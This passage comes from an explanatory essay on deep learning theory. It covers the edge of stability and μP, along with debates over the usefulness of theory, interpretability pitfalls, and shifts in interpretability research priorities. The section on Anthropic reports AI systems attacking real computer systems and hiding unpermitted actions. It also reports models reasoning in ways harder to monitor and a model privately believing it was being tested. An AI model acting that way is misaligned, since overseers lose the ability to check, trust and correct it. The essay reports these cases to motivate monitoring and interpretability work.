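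One would also have to decide in advance what counts as a theory. Kleiber's law would be hard to classify, because West, Brown and Enquist derived an exponent that later turned out to vary. Every regularity would also need the same amount of time to be explained. Newton's derivation came 68 years after Kepler's rule, and Bohr's came 28 years after Balmer's formula. Scaling laws became prominent in 2020, so their lack of a full explanation means little so far, whereas the species-area relation has had about a century.

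Finally, counting subjects would be better than counting regularities. All eight of Simon and colleagues' examples come from the physical sciences, which share much of their mathematics and many of their principles. The examples are therefore closer to one success than to eight independent ones.

But we can judge deep learning by its own record without such a survey. There is more hope of a theory in a field where theorists have already derived some regularities and predicted how they change than in one that has only smooth curves. Theorists have done this for at least two regularities in deep learning.

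### The edge of stability

In the earlier example with one parameter, training diverged when the curvature was greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, because each step overshot the minimum and ended further from it than it began. A quadratic loss with many parameters splits into separate directions that each behave like this example, with their own curvature. Training therefore diverges when the curvature in the sharpest direction is greater than 2/η.

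In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and others trained three designs of network on small photographs, using all the data at every step, and found that the networks moved to this limit by themselves. The sharpest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value, while the loss kept falling overall. When Cohen's team changed the learning rate, the curvature leveled off at the new value of 2/η. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

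Training doesn't blow up there because in a real network the curvature itself changes as the parameters move. A simplified example with two parameters, x and y, shows how this can help. Let the loss be

L = ½·y·x² − α·y

Here y is the curvature in the x direction, and the term −α·y is an artificial push that makes y rise. The slope with respect to x is yx, and the slope with respect to y is x²/2 − α. Each training step therefore gives

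new x = (1 − ηy)·x

new y = y + η·(α − x²/2)

Suppose that η and α are both 0.1, so the limit 2/η is 20. While x is close to zero, y rises by about 0.01 per step. Once y passes 20, x changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude. At y = 20.5, for example, each step multiplies x by −1.05. When x² exceeds 2α, or 0.2, the expression in brackets becomes negative and y starts to fall. Once y drops below 20, the swings in x shrink, and y can rise again. The curvature therefore moves back and forth around 20, because the instability brings it down.

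*Self-Stabilization* (2022) derives this negative feedback loop for general losses. According to Simon and colleagues, the loop arises from the third derivatives of the loss, which measure how the curvature changes from place to place. These turn oscillation in an unstable direction into movement towards flatter regions. In 2025 Cohen and others described the whole path of training as a smooth curve with oscillations around it. The smooth curve is the path the network would follow with tiny steps if the loss included a penalty on sharp curvature. Their predictions closely matched the paths of realistic networks.

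Within about four years, researchers noticed a regularity, explained why it occurs at that value, and used the explanation to predict things they hadn't yet measured. This is much better evidence for a theory than a smooth curve that nobody can derive. Economists have also derived Zipf's law for firm sizes from random growth without arriving at a unified theory, so a derivation doesn't guarantee one. But anyone can test the deep learning explanation by changing η and watching the plateau move, while economists can't set the growth rates of all firms to test theirs.

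Parts of the explanation are still missing. In the two-parameter example, the push α was an assumption. Theorists have proved that the curvature rises in deep linear networks, but they cannot explain quantitatively why it rises in ordinary ones. The 2025 description mostly covers training on all the data at once, while language models train on small batches with optimizers that adjust the step for each parameter. It is also unclear how the curvature affects which features a network learns or how well the network does on new examples.

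### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a set of rules for changing the learning rates and starting weights as a network gets wider. These rules are the basis of the method mentioned earlier for finding a good learning rate on a small network and using it on a large one.

A unit adds up n inputs from the layer below, each multiplied by its own weight. At the start the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If the inputs are about 1 in size and the weights about 1/√n, the sum is about 1 in size for any width. With 100 inputs the weights should be about 0.1, and with 10,000 inputs about 0.01.

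Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes don't cancel. AdamW, the most common optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If the learning rate is 0.001 and all the changes push the sum in the same direction, one step can change it by 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 in the narrow network, but by 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 in the wide one. A learning rate that works well for the narrow network would therefore wreck the wide one. To make the change in the sum independent of width, the learning rate for these weights has to be

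η = η₀/n

A programmer who finds that η₀ = 0.1 works best at a width of 100 can keep the same η₀ at a width of 10,000, where the learning rate, η₀ divided by the width, becomes 0.00001. Other layers need different rules. For example, the first layer's learning rate can stay the same because its number of inputs doesn't grow with the network's width.

Greg Yang and others worked out these rules by asking which combinations of exponents let training have an effect at infinite width without diverging. Under each of these combinations, the network either learns features or keeps them frozen. Of the combinations that let features change, μP is the one that changes them in every layer as fast as it can without making training unstable. In 2022 they confirmed on language models of several widths that the best η₀ stays nearly constant.

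In this case the theory came before the regularity. With the usual settings there was no constant value to notice, and researchers found one only after they used the theory to work out which quantity to hold fixed. The Titius-Bode rule never led to a discovery like this. The method seems unlikely to have worked so well if the mathematics of wide networks had nothing to do with real networks.

The theory gives only the exponent for scaling the learning rate with width, so programmers still have to find η₀ by trial and error. The theory also describes what happens as the width approaches infinity, while real models are far narrower than the number of examples they train on. The method saves money only if the best settings have almost stopped changing by the width of the small network, and the theory doesn't predict at what width this happens. More recent work suggests that a few summary statistics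 converge quickly as width grows under μP and roughly determine the best settings. One of them is the sharpest curvature of the loss, the quantity that stays near 2/η, so this work may eventually connect two theories that were developed separately.

Theorists have extended the approach to depth, but with less agreement. If each layer's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/depth, the representation changes smoothly from layer to layer. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/√depth, the representation also takes something like a random walk. The two choices produce different language models, and Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which limit is more important.

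### How useful the theory has been

The LessWrong reviewer of Simon and colleagues' paper thought μP was the field's only notable practical success. Theorists had otherwise mostly used their theories, in the reviewer's opinion, to produce more theory and to derive facts that experimenters already knew. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theory had not helped them with large language models. The reviewer argued that even μP could have come from experiments or from a much simpler model, and the short calculation with 100 and 10,000 inputs partly supports this.

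Deriving known facts is weaker evidence than predicting new ones, because a theorist who knows the answer can keep adjusting the assumptions until they produce it. But the criticism that deep learning theory only derives known facts goes a little too far, since work on the edge of stability and on the exponents of language models has produced numbers that researchers then checked. Nor does the simplicity of μP's derivation count against μP, since Kepler's rule can be derived in one line once someone knows what to assume.

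A recent research programme in the field also failed. Statistical learning theorists tried for years to explain why a model does well on new examples by measuring how complicated a set of functions it could learn. By the standard measures, a network with 100,000 parameters should have been useless on examples outside its training data. Many hoped that a better measure would solve the problem, until the 2016 experiment with random labels showed that no measure based only on the network and its training method could. That programme had sophisticated mathematics and many able people, as learning mechanics does now.

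The reviewer became more positive a few days later, after learning that μP grew out of earlier work on how signals pass through networks with random weights. They had thought of it as one brilliant person's achievement. They decided that a line of research that builds on its own results and makes correct predictions deserved more credit. They still considered the strong claim, that one theory will explain why networks do well on new examples and which features they learn, far from established.

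In a related discussion, a defender of theory compared the field today with physics before the Second World War. Physicists could not yet fully explain the Sun, but they had tools that eventually led to an explanation, and dismissing those tools at that stage would have been a mistake. The reviewer replied that those physicists already knew a good deal about the Sun. They knew from its spectrum what it was made of, had a good idea of where its energy came from, and had statistical relations between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars. Scaling laws are a fair counterpart to these relations, but deep learning has hardly any account of how training produces a capable system, which would be the counterpart to knowing the Sun's composition and source of energy.

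Simon and colleagues don't claim to have such an account. They defend "local theories" as already useful, citing μP, several new optimizers, and methods for estimating which training examples influenced a given output. They also argue that technology often comes before theory. Engineers built steam engines before anyone worked out thermodynamics, which later explained far more than engines, and the first aeroplanes helped motivate the theory of flight.

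Local theories might eventually join up, as the theories of electricity and magnetism did, or they might remain separate, like the ecologists' model of the grey partridge and their explanations of forests. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* strongly suspects that no full theory of deep learning exists, and expects that different aspects will need different approaches. The best sign that local theories are joining up would be using one to calculate a number, such as η₀, that another has to take from measurement.

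### A theory of averages and an account of one network

People who hope for a theory of deep learning often want two different things. One is a theory of aggregates, which would predict quantities such as the loss, the best learning rate and the curvature. The other is an account of what a given network computes, which we could use to find out why a chatbot refused a request or whether it is hiding something. Either could succeed without the other. Meteorologists can predict next January's average temperature without being able to explain a particular gust of wind, and a mechanic can explain how an engine works without knowing thermodynamics.

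The evidence for the two hopes also differs. Smooth loss curves, the edge of stability and μP concern aggregates or settings, so they are almost no evidence that anyone will be able to interpret a particular network. Simon and colleagues accept that a mechanics of training would not be enough on its own to interpret one.

Evidence for an account of a given network can also mislead, because a convincing explanation is easy to produce even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without allowing for chance, and found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. If each of 10,000 places has a one in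 a thousand chance of a false alarm, about ten will appear to respond.

Like sparse autoencoders, several other popular methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A plausible explanation is therefore nearly as likely when a network lacks the proposed mechanism as when it has it, so finding one barely changes the odds that the mechanism exists. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error, and testing it against specific alternatives. They also warn that several explanations may fit the same measurements equally well, in which case more data of the same kind won't decide between them.

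### Why Anthropic's team changed its aims

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the best-known teams studying what networks compute. For years the team's main goal was to understand the mechanisms of a network fully, by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026, that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

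One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Most of the other reasons concern urgency. People often check an AI model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems, including Claude, had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators wanted to know what the systems were "thinking" at the time.

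*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way of translating a language model's internal activity into text. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other is trained to recover the numbers from the description alone. The more accurately it recovers them, the more information the description must contain. The training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, but in tests on three Claude models the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with other methods.

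This is more an instrument than a theory. It can help an investigator with a particular case without giving any general principle, much as a doctor can use a scan without a theory of the body. The team at Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment.

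Two leading teams have given up full explanation as their main goal, which is some evidence that it is harder than they had hoped. This isn't strong evidence that full explanation is impossible, because a team worried about the next 18 months would put off a ten-year project even if it expected the project to succeed. It also isn't evidence against a theory of aggregates, which neither team was mainly trying to develop.

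### A more hopeful view of single neurons

Some researchers became more optimistic about full explanation at about the same time. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata reconsiders the evidence that he and Olah's other colleagues had found in the image network InceptionV1. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which helped persuade the field that networks pack unrelated features together and that researchers would need tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate them. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of them were.

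He calls this a working hypothesis and extends it to language models with up to trillions of parameters. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finds that neurons in language models usually have short descriptions that can be used to predict when they will be active. Its tests include comparisons with random directions, which help guard against the dead salmon problem.

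Neurons also seem useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons that respond to harmful text. These neurons generally detected such text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than programs trained on labelled examples. Changing the neurons' activity steered the models' behaviour about as well as methods that need training. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to show that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it without removing it.

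If these results hold up, there is more hope of explaining a given network than the decisions at Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggest, but the results would not yet amount to general laws. Readable neurons would let researchers describe each network separately. Those descriptions would apply to other networks only if the same neurons appeared there, and Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1–5% did. However, their models were small and used older designs. Since changing InceptionV1's design made its neurons so much more or less readable, it would be worth training several copies of a newer model from different random starts and counting the matches again.
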